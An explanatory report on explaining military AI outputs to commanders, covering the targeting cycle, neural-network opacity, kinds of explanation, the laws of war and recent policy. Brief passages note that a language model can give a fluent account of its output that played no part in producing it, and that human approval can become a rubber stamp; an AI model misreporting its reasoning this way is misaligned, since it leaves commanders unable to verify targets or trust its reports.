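# Explaining AI outputs to military commanders, from vehicles and targeting to strategic planning

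## What AI decision support does and what counts as an explanation

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, steer uncrewed vehicles, pick out possible targets and compare plans. Much of this work involves *AI decision support systems*, which give a person information, predictions or recommendations for a decision that person makes. The *operator* works directly with the system. The *commander* makes decisions based on its output, often without having seen the screen, and is responsible for the consequences. Many of these systems use methods that even their designers cannot follow from input to output. Researchers in explainable AI try to make up for this by supplying an *explanation*, meaning information about why a system produced an output or what the output is based on.

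Decision support is older than modern AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the 1970s, when developers built decision trees by hand. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. An officer who doubts the answer can check the formula. With machine learning, developers feed a system large amounts of data and let it adjust itself until its outputs fit, so there is no written rule to check.

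Nadibaidze and colleagues sort AI decision support systems into those that describe, predict or prescribe. Descriptive systems may, for instance, combine many sensor feeds into one map. Predictive systems include the US National Security Agency's Skynet programme, which reportedly used phone records from Pakistan to score people on how likely they were to be couriers for terrorist groups. Prescriptive systems recommend a weapon or a plan. A prescription needs the most explaining because it contains a description, a forecast and a ranking of what matters.

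### The three levels of war

The *tactical level* involves conducting single engagements, the *operational level* involves planning campaigns, and the *strategic level* involves setting war aims and resources. AI produces a different type of output at each level.

At the tactical level, software might propose a route along a dry river bed for an uncrewed vehicle that a platoon is sending forward with ammunition. The operator accepts or redraws the route in a minute or less. At the operational level, an image-recognition system might flag a warehouse as an ammunition store and propose it for attack, which is called a target nomination. At the strategic level, the output may be a *course of action*, one of the candidate plans a staff prepares for a commander. For example, the software might simulate an enemy's replies to a blockade and to a ground offensive, and rank the blockade higher. Vestner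 (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, lists uses of this kind, including predictions of how foreign states will behave.

The boundaries are loose, since campaign staffs also compare courses of action and a target nomination can lead to a strike within hours. As of September 2024, Nadibaidze and colleagues found few public details about strategic uses, and most reported examples came from the operational and tactical levels.

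### From the commander's aims to the assessment after a strike

Targeting is the process of selecting and ranking targets and matching a response to each. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides it into six phases, and its American counterpart, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), uses nearly the same ones. The phases overlap in practice. The flagged warehouse shows how they work and where AI can be used.

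The cycle begins with the commander's intent, objectives and guidance, which define what the force wants to achieve, the limits it must work within, and the places it must not strike. Simulations and threat assessments may already have shaped those aims.

In the next stage, target development, analysts study the enemy as a system and look for the parts that matter to it. Image models such as those of the Pentagon's Project Maven search drone footage for objects of interest, and the warehouse first appears as a candidate. NATO asks for positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty about both a target's location and its function. An image shows the location, but the function must be inferred, since an ammunition store and a furniture depot can look much alike from above. Staff then validate the target by checking that it fits the commander's objectives and the law, and that the sources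 behind it are accurate and credible. A validated target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply. Protected places go on a no-strike list.

In the third phase, capabilities analysis, specialists match weapons to the target and estimate the collateral damage. Software can recommend a munition and forecast the harm to people nearby. The commander then approves a ranked list of targets. When staff cannot mitigate collateral damage, NATO expects them to brief the weapon options to the commander, who can then approve or cancel the engagement. By this point several offices, and perhaps several models, have assessed the warehouse, and the commander sees mostly their conclusions.

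Mission planning and execution follow. AI can supply live information, such as a warning that people have entered the yard. In the last phase, assessment, the force measures whether the strike had the effect the commander wanted, and it should find out if the warehouse held furniture. NATO includes a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties in this phase. An image model could help by comparing pictures from before and after the strike.

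How long this takes depends on the kind of targeting. Deliberate targeting deals with known targets that staff have validated in advance, while dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually the current 24 hours, or that staff had not already selected. Staff may then have to develop, validate and rank an unexpected target quickly, which leaves them less time to read an explanation.

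Armed forces already ask for reasons when people nominate targets. Under US Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, planners receive "the nominating component's analytical reasoning" linking a target to the effect the commander wants. When software nominates a target, somebody has to decide what replaces that reasoning.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and human reliance

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Decision support leaves the selection, or at least the approval, to a person. Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one type of military AI often don't apply to another, and that is true of these two types. The central worry about autonomous weapons is that no human decides on the particular attack, while the worry about decision support is how well the human decides.

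Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that the difference can shrink in practice. Militaries link sensors, models and weapons into networks in which one system's output feeds the next, and the human at the end may become a "rubber stamp". One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Rejecting good advice is the opposite failing, and it also does harm. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose that 90 of 100 nominations are sound. An analyst who accepts them all is right 90 times and passes ten wrong targets. A warier analyst who rejects half at random is right only about 50 times and still passes about five wrong targets. An explanation that only raises or lowers trust in every nomination moves analysts from one of these behaviours towards the other. A useful explanation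 helps them tell the ten wrong nominations from the 90 sound ones. The US defence research agency DARPA had a similar aim when it launched a programme in 2016 to help soldiers "appropriately trust" AI. Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, takes up that phrase in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024).

### Why neural networks are opaque

A system is *opaque* when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Sullivan distinguishes three kinds of opacity in an essay for the Lieber Institute and expects military AI to have all three.

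The most obvious cause of opacity is deliberate concealment. Governments classify how their targeting software works, for good reasons. Such secrecy also exists within alliances, with or without AI. NATO acknowledges that its own staff may have limited insight into target development when member nations contribute offensive cyber capabilities. Disclosure to people with the right clearance can solve this problem. Opacity can also come from a lack of technical knowledge, when the facts are available but the reader cannot understand them. Training or a specialist on the staff can solve that.

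Neither helps much with a mismatch between the system and human reasoning. An artificial neural network receives an image as a grid of numbers. It multiplies them by stored weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple function and sends the results to another layer, which repeats the procedure. In training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples so that the final answer is right more often. A network may have millions or billions of weights, and usually no single weight represents "truck" or "loading bay". Even someone who checked every multiplication would not find a reason that a targeting officer would recognise as one.

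Researchers have isolated patterns of activity inside large networks that correspond to recognisable concepts, though only to a degree and with a great deal of computing. Sullivan quotes a scholar who holds that such models "are not intelligible no matter how much knowledge we possess", which is probably too strong as a general claim. Still, a commander today cannot get a full trace of what the network computed, and any explanation simplifies it.

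### The main kinds of explanation

Explanations differ in scope and in the form the information takes. Some describe how a whole model behaves, which helps a buyer or tester, while others explain a single output, which is usually what a commander wants.

| Kind | What the user receives | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | The general pattern of its behaviour | Across all nominations, vehicle traffic counts for more than building size |
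| One output | The grounds for a single result | The model flagged this warehouse because of trucks at night |
| Feature attribution | A share of the score for each input | Truck traffic added 0.4 to the warehouse's score and roof heat 0.3 |
| Saliency map | An overlay on the parts of an image that most affected the result | The overlay covers the loading bay and ignores the roof |
| Counterfactual | What would have had to be different for the output to change | With a stronger bridge, the vehicle would have taken the northern road |
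| Similar past cases | Earlier examples that resemble this one | Two confirmed depots with the same layout, and one that proved to be a grain store |
| Stated confidence | A probability or grade | 82 per cent likely to be an ammunition store |
| Record of sources | The data behind the output | The forecast of enemy reserves rests on one report, nine days old |

A simple display of feature attributions can rest on a lot of calculation. A common method uses Shapley values, which average what each input adds over every combination of the others. Suppose the model scores a building at 0.2 with no special signs, 0.5 with truck traffic alone, 0.4 with roof heat alone and 0.9 with both. Truck traffic adds 0.3 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes after heat, an average of 0.4. Heat adds 0.2 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes after truck traffic, an average of 0.3. The two shares sum to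 0.7, which is the rise from 0.2 to 0.9. These shares explain only the model's score. The analyst needs other evidence to determine whether the trucks carry shells or civilian goods.

Saliency maps can reveal that a model reaches correct answers by relying on an irrelevant feature. In one well-known case, an image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag that appeared on the horse pictures in its training data. A military classifier could rely on something equally irrelevant, and its test scores might look excellent until it was given pictures without that feature.

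A *faithful explanation* describes what actually produced the output, and many explanations do not. Some techniques fit a simpler model to the real model's behaviour around a single case and then explain the simpler model, so the explanation's accuracy depends on how closely the two match. Explanations written by large language models need even more caution, because a language model can produce a fluent reason that played no part in the result. Wood and colleagues note that vendors advertise these models as able to write narrative explanations, and that Palantir, a US software company, says users of its MetaConstellation platform can ask in plain English for clarification of its outputs.

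A confidence score barely qualifies as an explanation, since it gives a number without the reasons behind it. It can still be useful if the developers have calibrated it, so that about 82 of every 100 outputs marked "82 per cent" are correct.

### Predictability, traceability and reliability

Policy documents often list three other properties alongside explainability, and a system can have any of them without being explainable. *Predictability* is how well a person can foresee what a system will do in given conditions. An operator who has watched a vehicle avoid standing water fifty times can foresee the next detour without knowing why the vehicle makes it. *Traceability* is the keeping of records that let someone reconstruct later which data, model version and human decisions led to an outcome. A complete log may help an investigator afterwards without helping the commander understand the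 output when it arrives. *Reliability* is how consistently a system performs correctly in the conditions its developers built it for, and testers can measure it without examining the model's inner workings. An explainable system may also be unreliable, because an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model that is usually wrong.

Institutions draw these distinctions differently. Vestner reports that the US Department of Defense requires AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, with no separate entry for explainability. According to the Lieber Institute, NATO's first AI strategy combined "Explainability and Traceability" in a single principle. A force could meet much of either set of requirements by keeping good records, which is partly why people who all favour "transparent" AI can want quite different things from it.

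### Four positions

Some argue that commanders must be able to learn the basis for a target nomination in order to make the judgements that the laws of war require. Others give more importance to tested reliability and trained operators, because people can use a tool well without knowing how it works inside. A third group would adapt explanations to the level of war, the person's role and the time available, so a vehicle operator, a campaign planner and an investigator would each receive different information. The most sceptical argue that no explanation can keep a human in control once recommendations arrive faster than anyone can examine them.

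## The case that lawful attack requires an explanation

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, does not mention AI, but it requires whoever orders an attack to make certain judgements beforehand. The legal case for explanations rests on those judgements. In his essay for the Lieber Institute, Scott Sullivan argues that a commander cannot make them properly without knowing the basis of a system's output. In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers, who study law and AI, find no express ban on opaque AI in weapons, but argue that a state using a fully opaque weapon may be unable to meet its existing duties.

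Most of those duties appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified it, but much of this law binds every state as customary law.

### What a commander must know before an attack

*Distinction* is the duty to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from military objectives, and to attack only military objectives. Sullivan sees more promise for AI here than elsewhere in targeting, since a system trained on large amounts of data may identify targets more accurately than a person, and certainly faster. Distinction is harder when the target is a civilian who may be taking a direct part in the fighting. Civilians who do so lose their protection from attack. The US Navy's legal handbook, as Sullivan quotes it, does not define direct participation and calls for "an honest determination" based on the facts available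 at the time.

Suppose software marks a man as a fighter because he called a known militia leader three times in one night. He could be a lookout, or a doctor with a wounded patient. A commander who knows about the calls can ask what else the man did that night, but would have no obvious question to ask if the software gave only a name and a score of 0.9.

People can also gain protection, sometimes within seconds, by surrendering or by being too badly wounded to fight. *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) cites the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes and interprets this law, on how hard it can be in combat to judge whether someone is wounded in the legal sense and has stopped fighting. The test is what a reasonable fighter would conclude in the circumstances. A commander applying that test to a machine's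 classification needs to know what the sensors recorded and when, and the label "combatant" alone includes neither.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Lawyers judge the decision by what the commander could reasonably expect at the time, not by how many people died.

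Software may estimate the number of people in danger quite well, but military advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on changing plans. A system might rate the suspected ammunition warehouse as vital because the enemy is preparing an offensive. If the commander has just learned that the enemy called the offensive off, the ammunition matters less, and the same expected deaths may now be excessive. But the commander can correct the rating only if they know it was based on the offensive. Sullivan also quotes national positions that leave this weighing to people. Germany holds that "no abstract calculations" are possible when assessing military advantage, and Canada expects commanders to have an "honest and reasonable expectation" of what the attack will contribute.

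*Precautions in attack* are the steps commanders must take to avoid or reduce civilian harm. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that limit the harm, and take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout an operation. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. Sari and Evans point out that a headquarters that chooses its own time and place must therefore do more checking than a patrol returning fire in an ambush. To check the warehouse nomination, staff at that headquarters would want to know which images it was based on, how old they were, and whether any evidence contradicted it. An opaque nomination gives them only a location and perhaps a probability, so they don't know which facts to check.

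### From the duty to verify to the need for reasons

The argument has four steps:

1. Before an attack, commanders must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful.
2. They cannot verify a nomination without knowing what it rests on.
3. An opaque output does not give them that.
4. They therefore cannot lawfully rely on an opaque output alone.

The duty to verify is treaty law. The claim about opaque outputs is close to a definition, although opacity comes in degrees. Kwik and van Engers repeat a distinction between strong black boxes, which reveal nothing, and weak ones, which allow a loose ranking of the variables inside them. If such a ranking showed that truck traffic counted most towards the warehouse's score, an analyst could start verification there. The argument therefore applies fully only to strong black boxes. Most of the disagreement is about whether verification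 requires knowing the basis of the nomination.

Sari and Evans, who teach at the University of Exeter, work through a fictional case that tests this. The case comes from a set of cards for teaching AI ethics that Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory helped to develop. In it, a commander launches an urgent strike on the advice of an AI system. The data or analysis about civilian movements turns out to be flawed, and the strike causes excessive civilian harm.

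If the commander expected no civilians at the site, Sari and Evans see two lawful ways to have acted on the recommendation. The commander could have relied on the system if it could verify targets to the legal standard and relying on it was reasonable given everything else the commander could find out. Otherwise, the staff had to review the output themselves, which with an opaque system might mean collecting and reassessing all the available intelligence. A commander who did neither was doing "no better than flipping a coin", and the attack might have been indiscriminate from the start.

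Both routes have serious drawbacks. For a system to verify targets on its own, developers would have to turn legal standards into numbers, and there is no agreement on whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. In *Risks to IHL Compliance*, a set of slides for a talk in Brussels, Kwik (2026) points out that the law consists of abstract principles and that many of the people who must turn them into specifications have no legal training. Manual review avoids this problem but slows targeting to human speed, which defeats the purpose of a system bought for its volume, such as the Israeli one that officials credited with over 100 targets a day.

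Sari and Evans ask for more when the commander expected some civilian harm and accepted the system's assessment that it was proportionate. Unless the commander had reason for absolute confidence in that assessment, he or she had to understand, review and accept "the exact factual and legal reasoning" behind the recommendation. This is the closest any of these writers comes to a legal duty to obtain an explanation of a single output. Sari and Evans require less if the system only counts the civilians likely to be affected and the commander does the weighing. The commander must then make sure that the count is certain enough and consider it alongside other information.

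They also concede that commanders need reassurance that the system works consistently with the law, and that commanders may take this reassurance from the people who developed, tested and reviewed it. Good test results could therefore serve some of the purposes that Sullivan assigns to explanations, at least when the output is a plain matter of fact.

Kwik and van Engers also want much of the work of understanding a system done before it is used in combat. They think it unrealistic to expect a full analysis "when lives are on the line". The commander then needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in that situation, including how enemy countermeasures might affect it. In their view, developers should build in interpretability during design and testing, when they can still correct faults, and tell users about the weaknesses they find. Their later chapter, *Performance or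 Explainability?* (2023), turns this into a rule of thumb that once a system meets the legal minimum for both performance and explainability, performance should come first.

Their reasons also cover what happens after an attack. States must stop violations from recurring and prosecute the gravest ones. Investigators cannot correct a fault if they cannot find out why the system failed, and every other copy of the software may have the same fault. Prosecutors usually have to prove what the accused knew or intended. Kwik and van Engers cite *United States v. Coscia*, in which a trader's algorithm placed false orders to move market prices. The court found intent largely because of testimony that he had asked for that function. If the algorithm had learned to do this by itself while maximising profit, a conviction would have been much harder. An officer who never understood a targeting system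 could likewise avoid liability by saying that nobody could have foreseen the result.

Kwik and van Engers were writing mainly about physical weapon systems and set aside purely digital systems for tactical decisions, so their argument applies to target-nomination software by analogy. Sari and Evans conclude that software which merely advises a commander is neither a means nor a method of attack, so the duty to choose means and methods that spare civilians does not apply to the choice of that software. By the same reasoning, the legal review that the Protocol requires for new weapons may not cover it. They would judge differently if other units struck the nominated targets with no decision in between, because the software would then arguably be a method of attack. If human approval had become a formality, it would be unclear whether the software was merely advising or was a method of attack.

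### Informants, instruments and corroboration

Commanders have always acted on sources they could not explain. An officer may use an informant's report without knowing how memory works, and may trust a satellite navigation receiver without knowing how to calculate a position from its signals. If that is lawful, it is hard to see why an AI output should need more explanation.

The law gives this objection some support because it requires reasonable use of the information available and excuses honest and reasonable mistakes. Sari and Evans quote one scholar's view that planners should "regularly check that the sources and methods they are using are reliable". Planners can do this by checking a source's record, without examining its inner workings. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report of May 2026, quotes Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the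 US Joint Chiefs of Staff, making a similar point about a US strike that had hit an Iranian school. Corn said an inquiry would examine whether it was "reasonable or unreasonable to rely on the intelligence" and on any AI behind it.

Corroboration makes the objection stronger. Suppose a drone crew watches the warehouse for two days and sees soldiers unloading shells. The crew has verified the target, so it no longer matters why the software picked it. The legal position does not hold in this case, because an opaque output can lawfully start an inquiry, just as an anonymous tip can.

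The comparison with instruments fits some outputs better than others. Engineers can test a rangefinder against a measured distance, and a vehicle detector against photographs in which people have marked the vehicles. A commander can reasonably trust either one in the conditions its makers tested. Engineers have no comparable way to test a judgement about whether a civilian's conduct amounts to direct participation, or whether nine expected deaths are excessive for an attack on a particular bridge. An accuracy figure for those outputs would measure agreement with whoever labelled the examples. The commander would still have to make the judgement and would need the facts to do so.

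An intelligence officer can question an informant, but not opaque software. The officer can ask where the informant was standing, how he knew that the crates held shells, and whether he owes the warehouse's owner money. His answers may be false, but they contain details that someone else can check. A target nomination that comes with its images, their times and the reports behind it can be checked in much the same way. Questioning a language model in a chat window might not allow this, because the model's account of its own output may not be faithful, so the officer needs to examine the underlying evidence.

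Corroboration works only if the second source is independent of the first, and AI makes it harder to know whether it is. If 100 of 1,000 buildings are ammunition stores, an image model that flags 90 per cent of the stores and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other buildings will produce 90 correct flags and 90 false ones. A flagged building then has an even chance of being a store. A second source with the same error rates, but independent errors, would confirm 81 of the 90 real stores and only 9 of the 90 false ones, so a building flagged by both has a nine in ten chance of being a store. Each independent source with these error rates multiplies the odds that a building it flags is a store by nine.

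But the second source might be an analyst's summary that started from the model's flag, or another display fed by the same model. In the worst case it confirms all 180 flagged buildings and the odds stay at 1 to 1. Either way, the commander sees two sources in agreement. Without a record of where each report came from, the commander can't tell whether the building has a 90 per cent or a 50 per cent chance of being a store.

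This reply keeps the second step of the argument but narrows it. Commanders need to know what evidence a nomination rests on and which later confirmations depend on the same evidence. They do not need a trace of the neural network, and a saliency map would not help them judge whether the confirmations are independent. For proportionality, they also need to see any value judgement the software has made for them. Lyngaas reports a similar minimum, which is that the commander or the commander's advisers must know where the intelligence comes from, whether or not AI has sorted it.

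### What current texts demand

The duties in the Protocol bind states whatever technology they use. Texts specifically about military AI mention explanation more often, but they carry less legal force.

| Text | Force | Treatment of explanation | Date and latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Treaty, binding on its parties | Duties to verify and weigh; nothing on AI | 1977 |
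| UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239 | Not binding | Affirms that existing law applies to military AI | December 2024 |
| NATO AI strategy | Alliance policy | Explainability is a named principle | 2021, with a revision in 2024 |
| Political Declaration on military AI | Not binding | No mention | 2023 |
| UK ethical principles | Ministry policy | "Understanding" is a named principle | 2022 |
| US ethical principles | Department policy | Traceability is a named principle | 2020 |
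| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the department | Human judgement is the central requirement | 2012, with a revision in 2023 and another due in 2026 |
| Global commission's report | Advice | Asks for design that strengthens human understanding | September 2025 |

In the UN resolution, which passed by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions, states affirmed that international law applies to military AI "throughout all stages of the life cycle". Sari and Evans read the vote as significant evidence of state practice. The resolution leaves little room to argue that AI falls outside the law, but it does not settle what verifying a target nominated by AI involves.

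NATO went further in its first AI strategy, which required that military AI be "appropriately understandable and transparent". According to Sullivan, the revised strategy renewed the alliance's commitment to its principles but set no general or specific goal for achieving explainability. A procurement officer would therefore have no standard in it to test a product against.

The US-led Political Declaration leaves out explainability. Its signatories promised to develop military AI with "methodologies, data sources, design procedures and documentation that are transparent and auditable". Sullivan objects that this covers what goes into a model but not the model itself. An auditor could read the whole design file and still not learn why the system flagged a particular warehouse. Sullivan suspects that governments lost interest in explainability partly because generative AI arrived before anyone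 could explain it, and partly because many believe that better models are harder to explain.

British policy comes closer to a requirement. "Understanding" is one of the Ministry of Defence's five ethical principles. Under its guidance, Joint Service Publication 936, project teams must identify the groups who interact with a system and determine "the level of understanding they require". A commander and a maintenance engineer could need quite different levels. But the ministry treats this understanding as a matter of ethics. Sari and Evans count almost 50 paragraphs on ethical questions in the relevant part of the publication and three on legal ones. They want the ministry to work out what the law requires of these systems and tell industry before companies build them. Otherwise the ministry may have to choose between an expensive redesign and an unlawful deployment.

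The Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) in 2023. The commission's *Responsible by Design* (2025) lists "opacity and lack of explainability" among the common limitations of machine learning. One of its guiding principles is that people who use military AI should be able to exercise "informed human agency", helped by training and by features that improve their understanding. At the tactical level, it describes this as detailed knowledge of a system's performance, limits and ways of failing. A unit could know all this about the system as a whole without ever seeing the grounds for a particular output. Only one of the commission's five core recommendations calls for a legally binding agreement, and it concerns human control over nuclear weapons.

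American policy is changing fastest. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and rewrote it in January 2023. The rewrite added ethical principles that new weapons programmes must follow and lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) adds that those who authorise or operate the weapons must act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war. Lyngaas notes that the directive leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. Sullivan's essay more or less argues that judgement without reasons is not appropriate judgement, but a programme manager could also comply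 by training operators well and giving them a veto.

The directive also applies to weapon systems, so software that only nominates targets is a borderline case. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole software-driven chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right, which could bring decision support within the rules for weapons. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 created an opportunity for such a change by giving the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requiring it to review the text every year. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued for a more modest revision in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

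Contract terms have changed too. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the order implies that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. If policy and contracts add fewer conditions beyond the law, more depends on what "lawful" means, and therefore on whether Sullivan is right about verification. The Senate panel's rules would bind the Pentagon only if Congress enacted them.

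In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new joint targeting doctrine, the revision that bears most directly on target nominations, but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried its account. The new doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and includes a call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. It also has new material on reducing civilian harm. The latest public edition, from 2018, requires that planners receive the reasoning behind a nomination. Outsiders cannot check whether the new doctrine keeps that requirement or applies it to nominations that come from software.

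## The case that tested reliability and trained operators matter more

Soldiers rely on many things they can't explain, including each other, and the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood thinks they can rely on military AI in a similar way. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), he argues that responsible use depends on people who can predict what a system will do, and that explanations help them less than supporters of explainable AI expect. He still wants explanations, but mainly for the engineers who design and repair the systems.

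In making this argument, Wood assumes that armed forces act in good faith, which includes reviewing new weapons for legality as Additional Protocol I requires. The Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so he expects developers to choose cautious targeting settings. A cautious system makes fewer mistaken attacks but misses more real targets. He excludes systems that keep learning in the field, because they can change after testers have approved them.

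Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, defends the first assumption by arguing that no rules will matter if forces act in bad faith. That is a fair reply, but a force acting in good faith can still loosen its settings when it is short of targets. The assumption is also weaker for advisory software, which the Protocol's weapons review may not cover.

### Systems that need little explaining

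Armed forces have used autonomous weapons for decades, and most of these contain no AI. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radio signals from radars and jammers. Some anti-tank munitions find heavy vehicles by sound, vibration or radar, and close-in defences identify incoming threats mainly by speed and heading. Users need to know when these weapons work and when they don't, and ordinary weapons training can teach that.

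Wood develops the missile example in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024). An anti-radiation missile generally cannot tell a civilian transmitter from a military one. If a crew fires it where both are present and it hits the civilian one, Wood blames the crew, because the missile did what it always does. He calls this predictable misbehaviour, and knowing about it in advance is enough for a crew to prevent it.

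Wood also discusses simple AI, which people can follow without special tools, and opaque AI in roles where he thinks opacity does little harm. His example of the second is the AlphaDogfight Trials, part of DARPA's work on air combat, in which AI pilots reliably outperformed humans in several respects. Nobody can fully trace why such a pilot makes a particular turn, but Wood thinks targeting mistakes are much less likely in close combat between fighter jets than elsewhere.

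These points apply to a large share of current weapons, but not to the image classifiers and language models that now help staffs find targets and draft plans. Many of these systems are opaque and affect decisions about who may be attacked.

### Why explanations may not help in combat

Wood answers the common criticism that opaque AI is unpredictable with an example from Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote a report on military AI for the UN's disarmament research institute. A drone enters a network of tunnels to map them, and its operators can't know beforehand which way it will turn. Wood points out that they couldn't predict the route of a soldier or a simple program with fixed rules either, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. The useful question is what the drone will do if it meets a blocked passage. Extensive testing can answer many such questions without anyone understanding the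 model, although some situations will always be new.

The usefulness of an explanation depends partly on how closely a person supervises the system. If the system runs unsupervised during the mission, no one is there to read an explanation. Engineers could write one beforehand, but covering every angle, temperature and kind of light that might affect the result would make it too long to use, and a shorter version would probably omit something important.

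Wood sees a similar problem when a person can approve or stop an action. A short explanation may leave out the factor that the system got wrong. It can also mislead, as in computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's example of nearly identical heat maps for two completely different labels. Operators who have seen the system perform well may come to treat its explanations as justifications. A longer explanation might reveal the fault, but combat leaves little time to read it, and understanding it might take a programmer's training.

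Suppose the model flags the suspected ammunition warehouse partly because its training images included hardly any furniture depots. A short explanation might mention only the trucks at night, while a full one might include the shortage of depot images among several hundred other details. Wood's objection is strong if the operator has thirty seconds, but much weaker if staff have two days to validate the target and can ask an analyst to look into it.

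Wood also worries that if a system explains its outputs, a force may assume that anyone trained on a similar system, or any careful person, can operate it. The force may then cut the system-specific training that people need to recognise a suspicious explanation, and explainability would become a "check box" for permission to deploy. This is plausible, but Wood gives no example of a force that has made such cuts.

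Wood gives an example of people failing with a system that was not opaque in principle. The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. He attributes the disaster to failures in teamwork between the crew, their equipment and other units, and thinks better communication could have prevented it. The case supports his claim that understandable technology doesn't guarantee safe use, but it doesn't show whether opacity would have made a similar mistake more likely.

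### People as handlers of AI

Wood's alternative comes partly from walking his dog, Buddy. He can distinguish six kinds of sniffing, including one that means Buddy knows there is food nearby, is trying to reach it before Wood does, and needs to be put on a leash. Wood could tell a stranger that this sniffing is faster and more frantic than usual, but the stranger wouldn't know how Buddy usually sniffs. Similarly, an explanation of an AI output may mean little to someone who doesn't know how the system normally behaves.

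Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, develops this into a proposal for military AI. People should act as its handlers, much as soldiers handle combat dogs, and stay with a system throughout its life:

- Handlers join the work while developers are still training the system. They learn what data it uses, see its mistakes and try to trick or break it.
- During operations, they judge whether the system is suitable for the situation and stop a strike if using it would be too dangerous or unlawful.
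- After a failure, they help technicians find the cause and have a say in any retraining or reprogramming.

A force therefore can't buy a finished system and hand it to a new user, just as it can't buy a trained dog and expect it to obey a stranger. Wood also thinks this arrangement makes responsibility clearer, because the handler answers for what the system does.

The proposal relies on an idea of trust that includes more than accuracy. Wood borrows from the researchers Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people ask whether something is capable, reliable, sincere and ethical. A system that always finds and hits enemy vehicles may be capable and reliable while ignoring the civilians beside them. Another might strike less often because it holds back when civilians are near. Wood argues that repeated tests could show an opaque system to be capable, reliable and, in this limited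 sense, ethical. Sincerity is harder to show, since it's unclear what it would mean for software to be sincere.

Wood acknowledges that AI differs from dogs. A frightened dog makes a mistake in one place, but a faulty model may run on many weapons at once. Enemies can also jam an AI system's sensors or poison its training data. Soldiers' attachment to their machines is another risk. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Wood suggests pairing handlers with the software, which a force can install in a new machine if it loses the old one.

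Wood also makes two concessions that weaken the contrast with explainable AI. He accepts that explanations could help a handler who already knows the system, although they could also dull the handler's instincts, and he wants experiments to test this. He also admits that handlers need some technical knowledge, because familiarity alone doesn't ensure accurate prediction. Pet owners, for example, notice when something is wrong with their animals but don't always predict their behaviour well.

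A handler's intuition is also hard for anyone else to check. If the handler says the warehouse nomination "feels off" but can't say why, the commander can't see the reasons for either the nomination or the warning. Officers do act on such warnings from experienced soldiers, and stopping a strike on a hunch may be sensible. But approving a strike because the handler feels comfortable with the output is much harder to defend, since the commander must verify the target.

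### Human responsibility in an "AI-first" force

In 2026, the US government said that humans decide and commanders answer for the result, while its "AI-first" strategy called for rapid and widespread military use of AI. Like Wood, the government puts responsibility on people, but unlike Wood's handler, the commander it holds responsible may never have trained with the system.

Under existing policy, people already need some knowledge to carry this responsibility. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be "readily understandable to trained operators" and personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology. Wood thinks his approach fits these requirements, but notes that the directive doesn't explore how people should acquire that understanding.

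His answer would take time, because handlers would have to join development early, test the system themselves and remain with it after deployment. An "AI-first" force that buys many systems quickly may not have enough people to do this. Holding commanders responsible gives them a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help them identify which recommendation is wrong.

### Does explainability reduce performance?

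Part of the case for reliability depends on the claim that making a model easier to explain makes it less accurate. Wood describes developers as balancing speed and precision against the need for predictable and understandable systems. He also expects the demand for more capable military AI to make these systems more opaque. If an explainable system overlooked more civilians in its images than an opaque one, requiring it could get people killed.

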